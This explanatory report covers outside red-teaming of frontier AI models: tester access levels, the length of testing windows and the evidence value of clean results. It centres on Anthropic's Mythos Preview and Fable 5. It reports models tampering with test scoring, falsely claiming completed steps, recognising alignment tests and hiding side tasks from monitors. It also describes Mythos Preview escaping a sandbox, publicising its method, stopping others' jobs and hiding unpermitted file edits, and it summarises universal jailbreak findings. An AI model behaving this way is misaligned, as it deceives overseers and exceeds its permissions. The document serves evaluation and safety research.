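# Outside red-teaming of a frontier AI model after an earlier model raised alarm: methods, limits and checks on the evaluators

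## What outside red-teaming is and what it can show

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking or probing the model, or the safeguards around it, to find failures before others do. Companies that build the most capable models do much of this work with their own staff, but they also let outsiders do it, including government institutes, research groups, hired specialists and members of the public who look for flaws in return for rewards. Definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts as a red team any group of evaluators that searches for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse", while OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term only for stress-testing particular safeguards. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a field that has not agreed on scope, structure or criteria, and reports a suspicion that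 some of the work is done more for show than for safety.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic wrote that wider release of such models would need safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic rated Fable 5's underlying model slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, and the public version had new safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. In Axios'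 *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said that the company had tested Fable 5 itself and had outsiders attack it before release.

To show that this second release was safe, outsiders would have to learn how dangerous the model is without its safeguards, since a theft or a broken safeguard would expose it in that state. They would also have to attack the safeguards with the skill and patience of a real attacker and find out whether the model does harm that nobody asked for. Finally, they would need a way to check that the company runs the protections it describes.

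### Four jobs under one name

In a capability evaluation, testers measure what the model can do at its best, usually with the safeguards switched off. A finding is a completed task, such as a working exploit or a cyber range (a simulated computer network that the model has to attack in many steps) solved from start to finish. How much a completed task matters depends on what people could already do without the model, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team reports for rarely measuring that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes one trial that tried to measure it. Seven chemists with doctorates worked on a weapons scenario with the model, three others had only the internet, and outside experts graded the results. With only three people in the comparison group, a small difference between the groups would be weak evidence.

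A safeguard test instead examines the product as customers will use it, with every protection running. Testers look for a jailbreak, a way of using the model that gets past the protections to obtain forbidden help. The effort testers spend is as much a part of the finding as the jailbreak itself, because developers do not promise perfect protection. Anthropic, for example, expected its cyber safeguards to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts. A jailbreak's breadth also matters. A task-specific jailbreak unlocks one forbidden task, while a universal jailbreak unlocks most or all tasks in a forbidden area, so an attacker who has one does not need to start again for each task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked across all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied, according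 to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

Testers can also check whether the model lies, sabotages its assigned work or hides what it can do when no one is attacking it. A finding is either how often the behaviour occurs across many staged situations or a single episode that nobody requested. Anthropic reported one such episode with a later model, Mythos 5.1. An external partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment and read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the episode as low severity. Methods for this kind of testing are the least settled. OpenAI left it out of its playbook, saying that more work is needed on how the test set-up affects the model's behaviour.

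Outsiders can also review the company itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms or refutes a specific claim, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Company reviews look for false claims and for practices that fall short of a standard. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it retrained them to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do with them. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat that, so OpenAI had external assessors examine the method and results over several weeks, and it changed the procedure in response. Other reviews use only published documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares what developers disclose but does not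 test the models. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments dealt mostly with capability, increasingly with conduct, and much less with how companies govern risk.

Results from one kind of test do not carry over to another. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be highly capable, and a high score on a cyber range does not measure how well the public version's protections work.

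### Who the testers are

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5 in-house. In-house testers know the system best and have access to nearly everything, but their employer wants to release it. Contracted testers are often paid and often work on tasks that the company chose. Strictly independent testers pick their own questions and publish without permission. Few people who get early access are independent in that sense, because the company decides who gets it.

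Government institutes come fairly close. UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards at its own discretion, though Anthropic granted the access. Brundage and colleagues credit both UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with finding problems that developers fixed before release. METR, the best-known non-profit in the field, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete at a given reliability, measured by the time a human would need. Some groups specialise in one danger. Apollo Research studies models that scheme against their overseers, and SecureBio, which built a widely used virology test, works on biological risks. Commercial firms such as Trajectory Labs look for jailbreaks for developers.

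Bounty participants need no such standing. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, pays them for jailbreaks of Anthropic's safeguards. Uninvited researchers have no arrangement and attack the public product. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that developers need them because customers use AI systems in settings that no developer foresaw. But of the 12 reporting channels they surveyed, three accept anonymous reports, and Google's reward programme covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it distinguishes. Many jailbreaks are posted on social media instead of being reported through these channels.

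### One test, from first access to published report

In a hypothetical case, a developer invites a small research group with a background in computer security to test an unreleased model. The group signs a non-disclosure agreement. If the developer follows OpenAI's stated terms, it offers payment that does not depend on the result, though some testers decline it on principle. The access window lasts two weeks, from when the group first reaches the model to the day its findings are due.

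Outside red-teamers first receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training, which may differ from the released version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and later the launch candidates, so they could at least compare them.

The group first tests what the model can do. For this it asks for a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because evaluators could mistake the ordinary version's refusal for an inability. The substitute is imperfect, since Anthropic noticed that even its helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks.

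The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing power to bring out the model's full ability. It takes up most of the first week and largely determines the score. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI raised the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. The imagined group stops when its money runs out, so its score is a lower bound on the model's ability, and OpenAI asks evaluators to label such scores that way.

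In the second week the developer supplies the version it plans to launch, with its classifiers running. These are separate automated systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic screens cyber requests to Fable 5 in two stages. A detector checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and a second model examines whatever the detector flags and helps decide whether to block it. The group picks tasks that weaker models can usually complete when nothing blocks them. Anthropic built its own test tasks the same way, so that it could attribute a failed attempt to the safeguards and not to a lack of skill in the model.

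After three days, the group gets one exploit-writing task past the classifier, but the jailbreak works on no other task. The group reports it privately, and the developer adjusts the classifier. With two days left, the group tries again and fails.

The group then writes up its results, and the developer checks the draft for secrets and factual errors. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published require testers to get written approval before they publish, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A summary goes into the system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Readers may never learn that the group had two weeks, or that the classifier changed after the successful attack. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit details of the methods, and that some do not name the outside evaluators.

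### What a success proves and what a failed search proves

The imagined group found one jailbreak for one task and no universal jailbreak. Once someone has reproduced the successful attack, it shows that the version under test had that weakness. The failed search for a universal jailbreak shows only that these people, with these tools, found none in the days they had. How much that result proves depends on how thorough the search was.

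Evaluators need to check even a model's successes. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, METR's reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes through shortcuts in the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes.

Evaluators can calculate how much a search that finds no harmful answers shows. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts with the simplest case, a fixed list of *n* test prompts. If the model gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of such prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. AdvBench, a popular public test set, has 520 prompts; the largest set Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

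| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A clean result on 520 prompts rules out a failure rate of 1 in 100 fairly well, but it is almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. It shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 174.

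A clean result can also be stronger evidence than a harmful answer. Kaur asks how far a result on 520 prompts should shift the odds between some harm rate and half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean result shifts the odds toward the lower rate about fourteenfold. If it is 1 in 10,000, a clean result shifts them by about 3%, while a single harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 1 in 750, and above that the clean result is stronger. At 1 in 100, even a single harmful answer favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five.

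All of this works well for harms that turn up in ordinary use, but poorly for a determined attacker, who doesn't draw prompts at random and can reuse whatever works. The question then is whether an attack can succeed at all. Kaur argues that a reproduced success is strong evidence that it can, while a clean run of fixed prompts is close to no evidence that it can't.

A skilled search does better than a fixed list of prompts, but an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has made only one attempt. Its value as evidence depends on how much more often the same campaign would break a weak system than a strong one. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign that would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones shifts the odds ninefold towards the system being strong when it fails, as much as some 4,400 fixed prompts would at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If it would also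 break 85% of strong systems, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Those percentages are invented, and measuring real ones requires a positive control, in which the team runs the same attack on a system with a known weakness and counts how often it succeeds. Kaur writes that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost none publish the resulting rate. Without it, readers have to judge thoroughness from the team's skill, time and tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds among the things that can change the outcome.

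A control helps only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to block the release or remove the ability being tested. The model still answered correctly almost every time, so it did not appear to be hiding its ability. But in 52% of those runs, its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison runs. OpenAI therefore cautions against reading too much into the good result.

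## 2022 to early 2026: who was let in, for how long and with what access

OpenAI has brought in outsiders to red-team its major models since 2022, beginning with the image generator DALL-E 2. In August 2022, about seven months before GPT-4's release, it started recruiting experts to probe the model, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of published dates. OpenAI's priorities for GPT-4 were the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act autonomously or seek power. ARC Evals, which later became METR, ran the first outside tests of autonomy.

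*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that grew from these campaigns. OpenAI's staff usually pick the first areas to test, because they have seen early results and know where to expect new abilities. Ideally, for each area, they also ask who might harm whom, and how. They then choose testers with the relevant expertise, such as knowledge of misinformation and bias in images for DALL-E 3, or of science and security for GPT-4. The outside testers can add areas once they start.

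OpenAI next decides which version the testers will see. An early version without safeguards gives some idea of the underlying risk, but it is awkward to use, may understate what the finished model can do, and can be out of date by launch. The released product has every protection running, including action against abusive users, but the public is already using it. The interface also affects what testers find. API access lets them automate attacks, the consumer product shows them what ordinary users will see, and a purpose-built tool can display several answers side by side. Some testers explore freely, while others work from a fixed list of threats. They record each prompt and answer, usually with a category and a severity rating.

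The company can use those records to build tests that it can repeat with little effort. Red-teamers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its protections against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote the bad requests. Red-teamers also noticed that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI built a safeguard against this and a test for it.

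For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, OpenAI reused test sets from earlier red-teaming instead of commissioning new human attacks. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that on a set of attacks developed against another model, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers 51% of the time and o3-mini 26%. OpenAI expected this gap because the attacks were aimed at o3-mini. That also makes GPT-4.5's score hard to interpret, since testers who attacked GPT-4.5 itself might have found other weaknesses.

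Over the same period OpenAI added specialist organisations to the individual experts. In 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart, US AISI (now CAISI), jointly tested a version of o1 for biological, cyber and software abilities, as they describe in their *AISI Pre-Deployment Evaluation OpenAI o1* (2024). For o3, released in April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* lists both institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs as outside testers. Pattern Labs found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

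### How long testers had

Companies often don't say how long their outside testers had. To collect the available figures, miclchen had Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, do the research, then spot-checked and corrected it. OpenAI's system cards confirm four of the testing periods below, those for GPT-4.5, o3, o1-preview (in the o1 card, OpenAI, 2024) and GPT-5.5 (in the *GPT-5.5* system card). The other rows rely on miclchen's compilation.

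| Model and release | Outside tester | Reported window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | unnamed groups | "a number of weeks" | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's account | OpenAI; miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks | miclchen |
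| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI |

The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days. The six days for o1-preview slightly understate METR's access, because it had an earlier version of the model for eight days before that. Some other access periods overstate the time spent attacking the model. CAISI had Opus 4.5 for a week, but miclchen can account for only "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming".

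These windows may not be typical, because nobody published the length of many other outside tests. The gaps could bias the sample in either direction, since testers have a reason to mention a short window when explaining limited findings, and companies have a reason to advertise a long one. The rows also cover different kinds of test, so they can't establish a trend. Still, the longest dated window, for GPT-5, comes from the middle of the period and the shortest from near its end.

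Individual red-teamers often had much longer. OpenAI's recruits worked on successive versions of o1 from early August to mid-September 2024, while METR had the near-final model for six days. Red-teaming of GPT-4o began about ten weeks before launch. The difference is probably because a near-final model exists only shortly before release. An organisation that wants to measure what the public will get has to work quickly or accept an older checkpoint.

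### What fits into a week

Evaluators need time to adapt their tools to a new model, as METR found in its six days with o1-preview. METR tests models as agents, using a scaffold, which is software that passes the model a task, carries out its commands and returns the results. In METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, and it scored below models that were already public. METR then adapted the scaffold, for example by having the model choose among several options at each step. After that, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time.

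So a modest amount of tinkering changed the finding from worse than what was already available to about as good. METR could not tell how much more the model would have improved with further tinkering. Its reasoning looked strong, small changes had brought large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. OpenAI reports that METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. The model also made real progress on two of seven difficult AI research tasks, but slow access to it made the comparison with other models imprecise.

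When METR tested o3, it found that the model had tried to cheat in roughly 1% of all attempts, though the rate varied by task. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs and earned implausibly good marks. METR scored such runs as zero. It saw no sign that o3 was deliberately underperforming, but warned that the model's outputs might not reveal it.

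The group then has to write up its findings and get a draft to the company before launch if they are to influence anything. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and delivered preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model six days later.

A tester who is short of time can rely partly on the company's own results. In its week with GPT-4.5, METR ran what OpenAI calls "quick experiments" and compared the results with a subset of internal results that OpenAI shared. The two sets seemed to match. METR thinks checking developers' results this way is promising, and it saves work. But OpenAI chose which results to share, and METR ran too few experiments of its own to provide much of a check on the rest.

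*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) generalises from cases like these. It argues that evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing benchmarks and basic attacks and will catch obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the particular model or repeat failed runs. With a longer window, however, company staff must supervise for longer, the release may slip, and the model may change so much that customers get a different version from the one tested.

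Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment.

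METR, given a similarly short window for o1-preview, had published its findings with warnings. The two groups probably chose differently because they test for different things. A hurried capability evaluation still gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but a hurried search for scheming that finds nothing is very weak evidence, and readers could easily mistake it for proof that the model is safe. Apollo's refusal avoided that, but it also meant that Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from one of the few groups that specialise in scheming.

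### What each level of access reveals

The value of extra testing days depends on which parts of the system testers can reach. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each combining access to the model, information about it and time.

AL1 is black-box access, meaning the tester sends prompts and reads answers but can't see the model's internal workings. Unlike a customer, the tester also gets checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the option of turning the classifiers off, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). The company also describes its safeguards and makes brief statements about its internal results. For instance, OpenAI once attested to METR that nothing it had found internally contradicted METR's findings.

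SecureBio's GPT-5 results depended heavily on which version it tested, even at this level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the ordinary version refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent tests, where the model carries out multi-step biology tasks. OpenAI says the helpful-only version substantially outperformed experienced people in those tests but scored below them at automating a laboratory procedure. Less than a year later, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 checkpoints with the biological content filters off, but OpenAI says frequent refusals in one set of tasks still limited the analysis.

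The chain of thought helps a tester distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is holding back. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) reports evidence that automated monitors detect complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning. Black-box testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so their results depend heavily on their skill at prompting. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (behaviours that only a hidden trigger sets off).

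AL2, or grey-box access, also lets testers see how the classifiers respond to each message, change how the model selects its words, and read log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. With log-probabilities, testers can estimate how often a model would give a certain answer, even if that answer is too rare to appear in a few hundred prompts. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the worst case. METR believed that a small amount of fine-tuning would have raised o1-preview's results.

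The security objection is stronger here because an evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design, which are trade secrets. If leaked, a list of classifier weaknesses or the training examples that removed a model's refusals would also help attackers.

AL3 is white-box access. Testers can read and alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. They can use gradients, which show how small changes to those numbers or the model's weights would affect the result, and they can train the model towards their own objective. They also see full internal test reports and the exact thresholds that trigger filters. On models whose weights are public, researchers have used this kind of access to find harmful behaviour that prompting missed, and signs of deliberate underperformance. As far as Charnock and colleagues could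 tell, no external evaluator had tried it on a closed model as of January 2026. The companies worry that a tester could reconstruct parts of the model or, in the extreme case, its weights.

Charnock and colleagues believe that companies can manage most of these risks. Testers can work at the company's offices or through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers. Temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements are routine when outsiders inspect firms in other industries. It is harder to prevent a malicious evaluator from using a helpful-only model for a real attack, or an honest one who tests for several companies from unintentionally carrying know-how between them. The protections also need staff, and not every company has people with the experience or time to run them.

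The paper concludes that, on balance, AL2 is "clearly within reach" of frontier companies. The evidence for this is decent, since outsiders have received each of the main elements, including fine-tuning, log-probabilities and classifier responses, from at least one company at some point. But the paper has no example of one company giving one tester all of them for 20 business days, the minimum it sets for AL2. Generous terms in one respect also don't make up for restrictive terms in another. A tester with only a week can't read a thick file of internal results, and one who has the entire training set but only black-box access may still miss a backdoor.

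### What government testers did with deeper access

The most detailed account of access close to AL2 comes from Anthropic, which granted it. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work with the two government institutes on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. The arrangement began as consultations and grew into continuing access, and it covered models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

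Anthropic gave the government teams prototypes of the safeguards before they went live. It supplied models at every stage of protection, from unprotected to fully protected, so that the testers could develop an attack on the bare model and then refine it against each added layer of defence. The testers also received the design of the safeguards, a list of known vulnerabilities and the specific requests that the classifiers were supposed to block. They could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close. At critical times, Anthropic and the teams were in touch daily.

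The testers found several universal jailbreaks. One exposed a class of weaknesses, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. The testers also built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one. In September 2025, Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its defences. Some of the discoveries came before the models' release and others after.

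Anthropic concludes that deeper access made the red-teaming more effective and that sustained work uncovers more complex flaws than a single evaluation does. The discoveries are good evidence that the testers were skilled and that their work changed the product, but weaker evidence about the effect of access, because Anthropic reports no comparison with a team that had less access and doesn't give the hours that each jailbreak took. Anthropic also chose which discoveries to describe, and it has a commercial interest in reporting that its safeguards were repaired.

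Deep access also changes what a result means. Real attackers don't have the system's design details or the classifiers' scores, so a jailbreak found with that information may be out of reach for most criminals. If a team with deep access fails, that is more reassuring than the failure of a team without that access, because it is harder to blame on ignorance of the target. This kind of test is most useful to companies early, while there is time to redesign, and to the public late, when the version tested is the one people will use.

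### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Until mid-2025, companies decided how much time and access to offer. The European Union's AI Act then placed legal duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning dangers on the scale of mass-casualty weapons or large cyberattacks. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Act's July 2025 Code of Practice, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

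miclchen quotes an appendix that describes a period of at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, has the same number for substantially new systems.

The Code's wording on access is looser. Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean established best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but concede that others may read the Code differently. Some provisions are more concrete. External evaluators who monitor a model after release should have access to the versions with the fewest safeguards and to their chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that the same should hold before release, since the risk and cost to the company are about the same. Evaluation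 teams should also receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where these are relevant to the risk and the method. Somebody must also check that the safeguards work under attack. Charnock and colleagues assign this task to external evaluators, who would need detailed information about the safeguards.

None of the disclosed windows with a stated length reaches 20 business days. This count takes a week as five working days and treats every window given in days as working days, which overstates the length of most of those windows. GPT-5 comes closest, with 17 weekdays between METR's first checkpoint and its preliminary results. METR may have kept its access until the release, which would bring the total to about 20, but this is unclear from the public information. Google's "number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro could have been long enough, though it came more than a year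 before the Code.

The windows for o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3 also predate the Code, so they can't count as failures to follow it. Later windows were no better. After GPT-5, evaluators had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and eight days each for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5. UK AISI had three working days for Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the Code's figure. Charnock and colleagues ask for 20 business days even at AL1, the level they consider suitable for minor updates and low-risk models.

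None of this proves that a company broke the rules. The Code's figure applies to "most" risks and methods, so a company could argue that a particular test needed less time, and it may have given longer access to testers who never published how long they had. Charnock and colleagues at times call the 20 days a requirement, which is firmer than the Code's wording. Checking compliance would require the dates on which each evaluator gained and lost access, and for most of these models nobody has published both.

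## February to May 2026: Claude Mythos Preview raises the alarm

Anthropic's own staff were the first to worry about Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested that its general abilities would be very strong, and the company feared that it might damage internal systems when employees used it. Previously, staff could use a new model as soon as Anthropic's tests during training suggested that a checkpoint was ready. This time, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its coding tools for 24 hours while a small group tested it.

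### The 24-hour review

The group ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel. An automated auditor probed the model's behaviour, and the testers gave the model a week's worth of real requests that Anthropic staff had sent to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys, and it refused even under pressure. The testers found no sign of consistent hidden goals, but they noticed that the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not. It was also better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at carrying out a secret side task without alerting a monitor. Anthropic's research leaders approved wider use, and staff got the model on February 24.

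The worst behaviour appeared only after that. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use and testing, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, it stopped everybody's similar jobs. In a third case, it edited files it had no permission to edit and kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was using unwanted means to finish its assigned tasks and had no hidden goal. The company has not seen the final version do anything as severe.

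Anthropic later worked out why the review had missed this. Its automated auditor struggles to simulate very long working sessions, which is where the incidents happened. The behaviour was also rare, so testers needed many sessions to see it. A small group could not try the variety of tasks that the whole company would, and with only a day, they concentrated on blatant failures. A day was too short even for these testers, who had more access than any outsider gets. That supports Apollo Research's decision, a few weeks earlier, not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 after a short look.

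### Unknown flaws and a restricted release

Anthropic decided to withhold the model mostly because of a different set of tests. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team at Anthropic gave the model a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, asked it to find a security flaw, and left it to work alone. It found zero-day flaws, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. In many cases it also wrote a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to attack. One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security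 training asked the model to develop an attack overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

Zero-days make a good test because the model can't have memorised the answer, but they make it harder to compare models. The team therefore also repeated an older experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned those flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. That count overstates the model's range, because when Anthropic made the experiment into a formal test, almost every successful run used the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models after Anthropic removed those two. The set-up also left out some of Firefox's normal protections.

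According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's testers were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those blocks into a complete attack.

On April 7, Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders instead of the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits so they could find and fix flaws before similar models became common. In October 2026, it announced it would move Glasswing's members into a larger programme for vetted security professionals.

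Anthropic's scaling policy did not require any of this. Under the policy, the company assessed risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and judged catastrophic risk to be low in each. It withheld the model on its own judgement about cyberattacks. Outsiders therefore had no written threshold to test the model against, and another company with the same policy could have released a similar model.

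The evidence was also hard for outsiders to check. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details. They instead published cryptographic hashes of the unpublished documents, which readers can use later to confirm that Anthropic had the documents in April. The hashes don't show how serious the flaws are, so Anthropic hired security professionals to check the model's severity ratings. They had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of them. Thousands of other findings still awaited review.

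### AISI's cyber tests

The most useful outside numbers come from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports two kinds of test. In one, capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

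Each of those challenges tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack combines dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all attempts, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects a larger budget would have helped. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control environment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure is poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

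The ranges were easier than most real targets in important ways. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network at the start. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but it can't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. That leaves a large gap in the evidence for a decision about public release, although many organisations have weak defences.

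In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint of the same model. The checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

The move from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. Two checkpoints that each succeed half the time would differ by three or more successes in about one in four such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because even one success proves that the model can finish the range.

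AISI concluded that later versions of one model can change estimates of what the best AI can do, even without a new release. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some early benchmark results came from an internal checkpoint, while Glasswing's partners received a much stronger version on April 7. AISI measured that stronger version only in its later round, so its April post understated the capabilities of the model that partners already had. For about a month, the published scores on The Last Ones showed Mythos Preview level with GPT-5.5.

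Andon Labs, which tested how the model behaved in a competitive setting, also saw only earlier versions, which Anthropic says it regrets. Another external partner asked an early checkpoint to rediscover five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. The checkpoint found four, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but the partner had time for only a limited number of experiments. A single test of an early checkpoint can miss abilities that the released version has, so the score is hard to interpret without the checkpoint's date.

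### AISI's sabotage tests

AISI also tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research assigned to it. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company and has to complete a whole task without help. In some, the research threatens the model's own continued operation. Other AI models graded the transcripts, and people reviewed them. AISI found no case in which Mythos Preview started to sabotage the work, and the model almost never refused to help.

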